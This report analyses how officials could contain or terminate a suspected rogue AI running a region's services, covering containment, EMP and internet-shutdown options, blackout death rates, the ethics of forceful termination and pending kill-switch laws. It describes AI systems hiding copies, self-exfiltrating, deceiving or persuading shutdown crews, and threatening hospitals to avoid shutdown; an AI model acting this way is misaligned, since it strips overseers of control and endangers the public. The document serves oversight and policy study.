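After an accident, a shutdown could be as simple as disabling the channel through which several AI systems had been coordinating. Shutting down a hostile system is much harder, because it might have left inactive copies elsewhere and, if it is still running, might deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. The surest method is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the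 incident had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

The second step, checking every machine that the system could have reached, could account for most of the deaths in a shutdown. Stopping the regional system might take an afternoon, but the checks might take weeks, and during that time the region would be without any service that depends on those machines.

A participant in an exercise in Washington described a case where containment came too late. The exercise drew on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience. The AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but locking everything down took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely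 agreed that it would probably find a way to expand its power. The participant thought it hadn't helped that the players had also unplugged every AI that might have competed with it.

This account is one person's memory of one game. The players lost because they judged that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would outmanoeuvre everyone else. Players who doubted this could have made the same moves and declared a win. The delay in the game is more relevant to the regional case than the result, because officials there could also take months to agree on a lockdown, even after an unmistakable warning.

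### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined what the United States could do against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He assumed officials had established that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. The three that met this standard were electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system.

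The United States would create the electromagnetic pulse by detonating nuclear warheads in space. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. One detonation could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half of the peak strength. The pulse would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between detonations, and it is not known how much.

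Even then the AI might survive. Metal siding on a windowless building cuts the strength of the field inside by a factor of ten, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more than the computers, and people would then have lost much of the power and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using the pulse are extremely unlikely to all be met at once. If officials know which data centres they need to stop, as they might in the regional case, he would rather cut off power to those centres.

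A global internet shutdown wouldn't need nuclear weapons, but the internet has many owners and many spare routes. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Stop the routing. The largest backbone networks would all have to stop announcing routes to one another. Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States.
- Stop the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
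- Disconnect the cables and exchange points. There are more than 1,500 active exchange points by one count, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would get through by other routes.

None of these would remove the AI. People would have to do that separately, and they would have to organise it without the internet.

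The AI tools are the most speculative option. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and delete it. People would want to keep such a tool under tight control, which might leave it too weak to win. But it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could break into. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they could get out of control themselves. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they don't immediately cut off the computing and power that the rogue AI depends on.

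Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should coordinate in advance and put most of their effort into prevention. His analysis is preliminary, and some of the uncertainties can't be resolved without detonating a weapon. He also left out local measures and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he calls these likely critical parts of an overall strategy. His pessimism about global weapons is therefore weak evidence about whether the regional authority could stop or bargain with one system in a known building.

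### What real power cuts have done

Nobody has measured the deaths from shutting down an AI that a region depends on. The closest evidence comes from large power cuts.

In August 2003, on a day when temperatures passed 90 degrees Fahrenheit, a blackout hit all of New York City, home to more than eight million people. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the pattern from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather and season. They found that accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, and estimated about 90 extra deaths in total. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists some possible reasons: lifts and subways stopped, ambulances took longer to answer calls, and pharmacies closed. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that drinking water pumps also failed in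 buildings with more than six floors.

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid. About 12 million people lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The state's final count was 246 deaths. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 people died of cold, 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for instance when their dialysis or oxygen was interrupted, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 22 died on dangerous roads, and many of them might have died even without the outage.

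The state may also have missed many deaths. The health department, Texas DSHS (2021), reported only deaths that a medical certifier had verified as related to the storm. When the official count was 151, the news site BuzzFeed estimated that the true number was four or five times higher, or roughly 600 to 750 deaths (Texas Tribune, 2022).

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials confirmed eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Spain's increase was no longer clear over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people had died a few days earlier than they would have without the blackout.

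Applied to the four million people in the regional case, the death rates from these events give the following figures.

| Power cut | People affected | Estimated deaths | Same rate among four million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | Over 8 million | About 90 | About 45 |
| Texas, 2021 | About 12 million | 246 (official) | About 80 |
| Spain, 2025 | About 45 million | 167 (28 to 300) | About 15 (2 to 27) |

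BuzzFeed's estimate for Texas would raise the state's figure to between 200 and 250. All of these figures are far below the 4,000 deaths assumed earlier for a shutdown in the regional case. If a shutdown killed only 80 people and worked four times in five, the suspicion threshold would drop from 1.4% to about 0.03%. Officials can't use the formula to decide whether so little suspicion morally justifies even 80 deaths.

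But a shutdown could be much worse than these power cuts, which lasted hours or days. If people died at the same rate as in New York's blackout, counted as two days long, a month without power would kill nearly 700 people in the region. The daily toll would probably rise as hospital generators ran out of fuel and patients ran out of medicine. The regional AI also runs water, hospital supply and payments, so a botched shutdown could cut off all of these at once, and officials might not dare to switch them back on until they had checked every machine. A toll of 4,000 is plausible for a shutdown like that, but far too high for a suspension after which crews restore services the same day.

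Officials would also struggle to count the dead. Death notifications stopped reaching the national mortality monitoring system during the Spanish blackout and did not resume for a few days (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*). The regional authority would need to count deaths on paper to know whether its shutdown was killing more people than it had expected.

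### Making a shutdown affordable

Preparation can reduce the harm a shutdown causes. Gruetzemacher calls this preparation resilience and divides it into two parts. The first keeps containment possible, for example by giving every large power plant a physical off switch that no cyberattack can bypass, or by designing robots that stop unless human-controlled equipment regularly authorises them to continue. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar licensing scheme for AI chips in 2024. The second part makes containment less deadly, with reserves of food and medicine, and backup power.

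Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they know the harm will be manageable, and that a credible threat of shutdown might also deter a hostile AI. The point about leaders is plausible, but deterrence is more speculative because it depends on how a rogue AI would weigh the risk of being shut down, which nobody knows.

Some evidence suggests that backup services save lives. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma, residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week than residents of homes that kept it. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* also found higher mortality in the 231 Texas homes that reported losing power or water. The homes that lost power may have been in places that the storms hit harder, so backup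 generators might not have prevented all of the extra deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou mention backup power as one possible reason why Portugal did better than Spain, but they couldn't test this.

The regional authority could start by protecting the people most at risk. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. If the region has a similar rate and its households average 2.5 people, about 120,000 homes would need help. A printed list of their addresses and a stock of charged batteries would probably save more lives in a shutdown than most of the more sophisticated measures. Carbon monoxide alarms and warnings about indoor generators would also help, since poisoning and fires caused four of the eight deaths that officials confirmed in Spain and Portugal.

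Manual operation needs practice as well as equipment. The authority could have human crews run the services in one district for a weekend, then in a larger area for a week. The crews would soon find the valves nobody can turn and the passwords only the AI has. Officials would also get a much better estimate of how many people a real shutdown would kill.

Even if the first drill took place in the district where deaths have risen, a weekend would be much too short for officials to tell whether fewer people died while the AI was out of the way. García-García and colleagues estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over the three days from the start of the blackout, but even in such a large country they couldn't rule out chance, because similar increases had occurred in earlier years without a blackout. The crews would probably have to run the district for months before officials could learn anything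 about the AI from the death figures.

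## The argument for forceful termination and its objections

Officials who can't prove that the regional system is rogue could still decide to destroy it. Forceful termination means doing so without the agreement of the system or of the people it serves, by seizing the building if necessary. An official who favours it needs five premises:

1. Delay lets the system entrench itself, so later action will be harder.
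2. No milder measure would be enough.
3. Termination would prevent more harm than it does to the people who depend on the system.
4. Those people's support for the system is no bar.
5. The system has no claim of its own that outweighs all this.

If any of these is false, the argument supports something less drastic, such as suspending the system or asking the residents first.

### Who gains from delay

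A rogue system could use any delay to spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while AI systems stay in data centres, but much harder once they have spread to personal computers, when finding every copy might be impossible. Gruetzemacher calls the period before this spread the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system already operates independently but still needs machines that people can identify. Officials who miss this window may never have as good a chance to shut the system down.

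Meanwhile, people may lose the ability to replace the system. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss mathematically. In the model, people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have, so recovery almost stops once nearly everyone has forgotten it. According to the paper, current evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss but not the sudden thresholds it predicts.

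But the authority can also use the time. Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that a few months of preparation would halve the deaths from a shutdown to 2,000 but make the system harder to stop. After one alarm, when there is a 1.8% chance that the system is rogue, waiting lowers the expected number of deaths if the shutdown's chance of working, initially 80%, stays above about 61%. After two independent alarms, when the chance that the system is rogue is about 24%, the threshold rises to about 79%. Both thresholds would be higher if they included the people a rogue system would kill during the delay. The premise is therefore weak when suspicion is low and fairly strong when it is high. Even then, it only supports acting soon, which officials could also do by suspending the system.

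### Would something milder be enough?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what must happen for an off switch to end the danger. People must notice the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They may also have to deal with outputs that others have already acted on. In the regional case, a chain of pharmacies might keep using a delivery schedule that the system produced last month, and neither suspending nor terminating the system would fix that schedule.

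Hidden copies aren't a reason for termination either. Erasing the known copies would leave the hidden ones running and destroy evidence that might have helped engineers recognise them.

Termination prevents anyone from restarting the copies it erases, whereas someone could steal a sealed copy, or a later government could switch it back on. The authority could reduce this risk by storing the copy offline and splitting the keys between, say, a court and a university. Keeping a copy would also let the authority restart the system if the deaths turned out to have another cause.

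Limiting what the system can do is milder still. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that AI differs from ordinary machinery because it can model its own off switch and act to defeat it. The paper therefore favours gates and permissions outside the system, which work without its cooperation. In the regional case, engineers could fit the valves with mechanical stops that guarantee every district a minimum flow of water, whatever the system commands. The stops would protect the supply from a hostile system, a fault or a badly chosen goal, and officials wouldn't need to know which it was.

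*The Law of Stop* also discusses the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's design for a system whose main goal is to be shut down. A weak system can't achieve this and does its assigned work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment would switch itself off. The paper's objection is that the design protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems. At a waterworks, a more immediate problem would be that the pumps could lose their controller without warning.

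Officials might also try negotiating with the system before using force. These options make it hard to defend the premise that nothing milder would work. The premise would be true if the authority couldn't keep a sealed copy safe, or if destroying the system were the only way to stop it quickly.

### Harming people who depend on the system

Suppose a resident uses an oxygen machine at home. She threatens nobody, but a shutdown might kill her. Philosophers call someone like her an innocent shield, because defenders can't attack the threat without endangering her. The usual example is a hostage whom an attacker holds in front of himself. The authority itself connected this resident to the system, so it probably owes her more protection than a stranger would owe a hostage.

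She isn't liable to harm, so harming her would violate her rights. Many philosophers accept a lesser-evil justification in such cases, which permits infringing a person's rights to prevent a much greater harm. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, Bowen (2021) supposes that it is permissible to kill one person to save five but not to kill two, and lets readers who disagree change the numbers.

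The suspicion threshold has no such margin, so a shutdown counts as justified once it prevents slightly more deaths than it causes. If a shutdown had to prevent five deaths for each one it caused, the threshold would rise from 1.4% to about 7%, or to about 17% if the same margin applied to deaths from the system's retaliation. Justifying a shutdown would then take two independent alarms instead of one.

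*Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* (2018) argues that the prospect of benefiting doesn't weaken a person's protection against harm. This would mean that the woman's protection isn't weaker just because she also stands to gain from the shutdown. The paper rejects the view, which Bowen attributes to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, that rescuers may expose the people they are trying to save to greater risks than they may impose on third parties.

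In the regional case, a person who depends on electric medical equipment may not benefit from a shutdown. If all 4,000 shutdown deaths fell among the region's roughly 120,000 users of such equipment, each would face a 3.3% risk of dying in the shutdown. If a rogue system would kill one resident in ten at random, leaving the suspected system running would expose each user to a risk of about 0.18% after one alarm and 2.4% after two. Even if shutdowns work four times in five, these users would be safer with one only if the probability that the system is rogue were above about 48%. Below that, the authority would be risking their lives to protect other people, and it should admit this to them.

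Officials might reply that they don't intend anyone's death. The doctrine of double effect gives this some moral weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a traditional version with four conditions:

- The act must be good or neutral in itself.
- The person acting must not want the bad effect, and must avoid it if possible.
- The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one.
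- The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the bad one.

A shutdown can meet the conditions about intention and means, since it would work just as well if every patient survived. A plan to black out the district until its residents turned against the system would not meet those conditions, because it would depend on the residents' suffering.

The political theorist Michael Walzer adds that people must minimise the harm they foresee, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. The authority would therefore have to deliver batteries and staff the hospital generators before the switch-off, even though this might reveal its plans.

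Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that the doctrine is false or unimportant if people have stringent moral rights. On their view, the woman's right not to be killed doesn't depend on what the officials intended. The doctrine also has a practical problem. Joshua Knobe's research, described in the Stanford entry, suggests that people's moral judgements influence which effects they call intentional. An official may therefore call the deaths a side effect because he already supports the shutdown. Double effect is more useful for ruling out certain plans than for deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

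### Can the residents refuse?

Bowen argues that if someone competently refuses to be defended, it is generally wrong to defend them in a way that puts them at risk. Suppose an attacker is about to paralyse a woman from the waist down, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting him. The shot has a 5% chance of disabling one of her arms. Bowen thinks the passer-by may shoot if she is unconscious, but not if she is able to decide and says no.

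Members of a group rarely all agree, and Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman object that requiring majority consent would let a majority veto the rescue of everyone else. They imagine that the American Confederacy had won its independence and kept slavery. They think it would be absurd if the North could intervene only with the consent of most of the slaves. The problem is worse in the regional case, because residents of the safe districts could outvote the district where people are dying.

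Bowen agrees that a majority vote shouldn't settle the matter, but thinks each refusal still counts. If someone refuses, rescuers can't use the benefit to that person to justify the rescue, but they must still count the risk to that person against it. People who consent have accepted the risk to themselves, so that risk no longer counts against the rescue.

Applying this to the regional figures can make a large difference. If 60% of residents refuse and the risks are spread evenly, a shutdown with an 80% chance of working breaks even at a suspicion of about 2.3%. If 90% refuse, it doesn't break even at any level of suspicion, because retaliation for failed attempts would, on average, kill more of the people who refused than a shutdown would save among those who agreed.

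All this assumes that the refusals are competent, but a persuasive system might have shaped them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people compared with skilled humans. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), first released the study in June 2026. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the AI or human persuaders tried to convince.

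In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Compared with that group, AI moved people's views by about 13 points, while ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters improved only to 9.7 after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the same AI. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

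The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

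When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect, or any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, usually for about a quarter of an hour. A system that residents use every day could repeat its arguments, but the researchers didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last.

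Such a system wouldn't need to be among the most advanced. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports on a study with nearly 77,000 UK participants, which found that developers could train small, widely available models to be as persuasive as very large ones.

These results are a good reason to distrust a vote held the day after the system has campaigned for itself, but they don't justify ignoring it. Human campaigners also change minds, and any government could claim that voters who disagree with it were manipulated. The authority would have a better reason to set a vote aside if the system had given residents false death figures, because they wouldn't have known what risk they were accepting. The authority should have to show that the figures were false, publish the correct ones and hold another vote from which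 the system is barred from campaigning. If residents still want to keep the system, it becomes much harder to argue that they don't understand their own interests.

### The system's own claim

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Nobody knows whether any AI system does. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, meaning roughly that they can set and pursue their own goals. Either might be enough for moral status. They did not claim that any existing system had moral status, but they advised companies to start assessing their systems for it.

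Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people take proportionate precautions whenever there is a realistic possibility that a being can feel. He also warned that language models have learned from so much human writing that they can produce convincing signs of feeling without feeling anything. If the regional system begged officials not to erase it, its pleas would therefore be very weak evidence that it could suffer.

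Moral status wouldn't protect a system that was really killing people, any more than it protects a human attacker. Moral status matters much more if the system is innocent, because termination might destroy a being that had done nothing wrong. Even so, a single being would hardly outweigh thousands of people. The calculation could change if there were thousands of running copies and each counted separately, but nobody has a settled way to count them.

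Suspension answers much of this worry. If officials keep the system's weights and memory intact, they can restart it once they know more, and any being in the system will have lost time but perhaps nothing else. This answer weakens the longer the suspension lasts, because a permanent suspension is hard to distinguish from termination. Storing a copy costs little compared with the rest of a shutdown, so even a small chance that the system has moral status is a reason to keep one.

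### Three variants of the regional case

The table shows how the premises fare when the facts of the regional case change.

| Premise | The deaths have an innocent cause | Residents vote to keep the system | The system threatens residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay makes later action harder | Fails | Uncertain | Probably holds |
| Nothing milder is enough | Fails | Fails | Fails in most cases |
| Termination prevents more harm than it does | Fails | Depends on the suspicion and the number who refuse | Depends on whether the system can carry out the threat |
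| Support is no bar | Fails | Fails unless false information decided the vote | Fails if residents reasonably fear retaliation |
| The system has no outweighing claim | Uncertain | Uncertain | Holds |

In the first variant, the heat killed the residents. Old cables in the district were overheating, and the system cut the power for short periods to prevent fires. A shutdown might kill 4,000 people without saving anyone, and the heat would go on killing others. Replacing the cables would be enough, and a delay would give engineers time to find them. The residents would also have good reason to support the system.

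The authority might not know any of this when it decides. Officials who acted on two independent alarms might deserve no blame, but they would still have killed people. If they had suspended the system instead, they could at least have restored it once somebody inspected the cables.

In the second variant, 60% of residents vote to keep the system and the suspicion stands at 24%. On Bowen's view, a shutdown still passes the break-even test. If it also had to save five people who agreed for each person it killed who had refused, officials would need a suspicion of about 12%. If the five-to-one margin also applied to deaths from retaliation, no level of suspicion would be enough. People who accept the same figures can therefore still disagree about whether a shutdown is justified.

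But people who vote against termination may still accept inspections and mechanical stops on the valves. The authority could start with these and offer manual services in districts that want them. This would respect more people's choices than a single decision for the whole region, and it would protect the district where people are dying even if the other districts outvoted it.

In the third variant, the system tells officials that hospitals will lose their supplies if anyone enters the data centre. Their suspicion would rise sharply, even though the threat might be empty. If the threat is real, retaliation might cause far more than the 200,000 extra deaths assumed earlier. If it caused a million, a shutdown would need about a 72% chance of working even if officials were certain that the system was rogue.

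The opposition of residents to a shutdown under such a threat should still count, even if they aren't choosing freely. They face a real danger whoever created it, and a person can competently refuse a rescue that is likely to get them killed. Bowen's hostage example also applies to how a rescue is carried out. A regime holds 100 hostages and plans to kill 50. Rescuers can storm the building in a way that risks five hostages' lives, or in a way that saves all 100 but risks five of their own soldiers. Bowen thinks it is wrong to shift the extra risk onto hostages who have refused the rescue. By the same reasoning, the authority's crews should accept more danger themselves, for instance by staying at the hospitals to run supplies by hand.

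Any claim the system had to be left alone would be weakest when it is threatening hostages, because officials may stop even a being with full moral status from killing them. But the threat gives officials little reason to prefer termination to suspension. They have to stop the system before they can erase it, so suspension should provoke no more retaliation than termination would. A preserved copy might also help engineers find and cancel any attack the system had prepared. Termination would be the better choice if destroying the machines were the only way to stop them before the system could carry out its threat.

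## Who may order a shutdown under national law

Officials who decide that a shutdown is justified still need legal authority to order one. Governments have written very few laws for this purpose. At the start of December 2026, several American proposals were awaiting a vote, and the European Union had a power in force that partly covered such a shutdown. Elsewhere, officials would mostly have had to rely on laws written for wars, floods or network security.

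A shutdown law needs to settle at least these points:

- which systems it covers
- what must happen before anyone can give the order, and how sure they must be that it happened
- who gives the order, and who can challenge it
- what happens to a company that disobeys
- when the system may run again

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July, which contains the following provisions.

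The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It binds a company that offers such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered systems and companies each year.

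Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
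- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a much higher bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A delivery system that met its punctuality target by no longer serving remote villages would arguably qualify under the bill, even if its owner could fix it in an afternoon.

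The bill is stricter about timing, because the incident must already have occurred. It doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be. But two independent alarms raise the chance that the regional system is rogue to only 24%, and a Secretary who accepted that figure could hardly determine in good faith that the system had gone rogue. On the earlier figures, a shutdown that kills 4,000 people and works half the time is worth ordering once that chance reaches 4%. The bill would therefore block some shutdowns that the suspicion threshold supports. It mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the graduated controls that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to build.

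A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Because the company keeps the weights, even a complete shutdown under the bill only suspends the model.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't say when an order expires or what would justify a restart, and it has no procedure for lifting the order if the company takes three months to fix its model.

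American courts have allowed officials to issue orders before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials immediately stop work at a surface mine that put the public in imminent danger. The Court relied partly on the law's specific criteria and its provision for prompt review afterwards. The Kill Switch Act also provides for prompt review, but "a goal that is not a goal intended" is a much vaguer criterion than imminent danger from a mine.

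Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would quickly ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might prefer to pay the fine while it contested the order. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to sue for an injunction, which would make it harder for the company to simply pay and keep operating.

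The bill also excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which protects laboratories that provoke a model to find its faults. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached another company's live systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The model's unreleased status is a bigger obstacle to applying the bill, which covers only companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn money from it. The sponsors still presented the bill as an answer to this incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

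On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. Developers know their systems best, but they also lose the most money by stopping them. In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could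 mean more delay.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before anyone died. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep stricter laws, but its text was still unavailable a week later.

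Three other House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on the same day. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post, objects that phrases like this require judgment without specifying what evidence would be enough. The objection is fair, but a capable system could easily stay under a numerical trigger.

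In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch, and the following year he signed a law based mainly on disclosure, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts. After the summer's incidents he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It only told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether several changes to the law were feasible, though some coverage made it sound like a shutdown order. One of these changes was a kill switch for the most advanced models, which independent organisations would test regularly.

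According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the agencies' report proposes that state officials could halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" that it was about to cause a catastrophe, or that people were at serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, two requirements that the federal bill lacks.

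California would normally act only if the developer failed or refused to, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe was imminent. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, about three times the length of the recorded attack on Hugging Face.

None of this is binding until California's legislators pass it. They return on 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

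| Measure | Who orders the stop | Trigger | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Left to the developer | Denied fast passage in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Revised text awaited |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal officials | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
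| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Awaiting legislation |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | In force |

The next Congress may be friendlier to these bills, since Democrats will control both chambers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could win that much support.

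### Powers already in force

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is a lower standard than proof. The article suits a model on sale across Europe better than one running a waterworks, because it sets no emergency timetable and relies on the provider to act.

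The EU's rules for high-risk AI come closer to the regional case. They cover AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must have a stop button or a similar way to halt it safely. An organisation must suspend its use of the system if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health or safety. This is a low standard, and in the regional case the duty would fall on the authority itself. But these rules don't apply until December 2027.

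Britain has no law written for stopping an AI model, but its Civil Contingencies Act 2004 fits the regional case well. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, water or energy. The emergency need only be "about to occur". The regulations can let officials requisition or destroy property, so the government wouldn't depend on a company's cooperation. They must be proportionate, and they lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. No government has used the power against an AI, and ministers didn't use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

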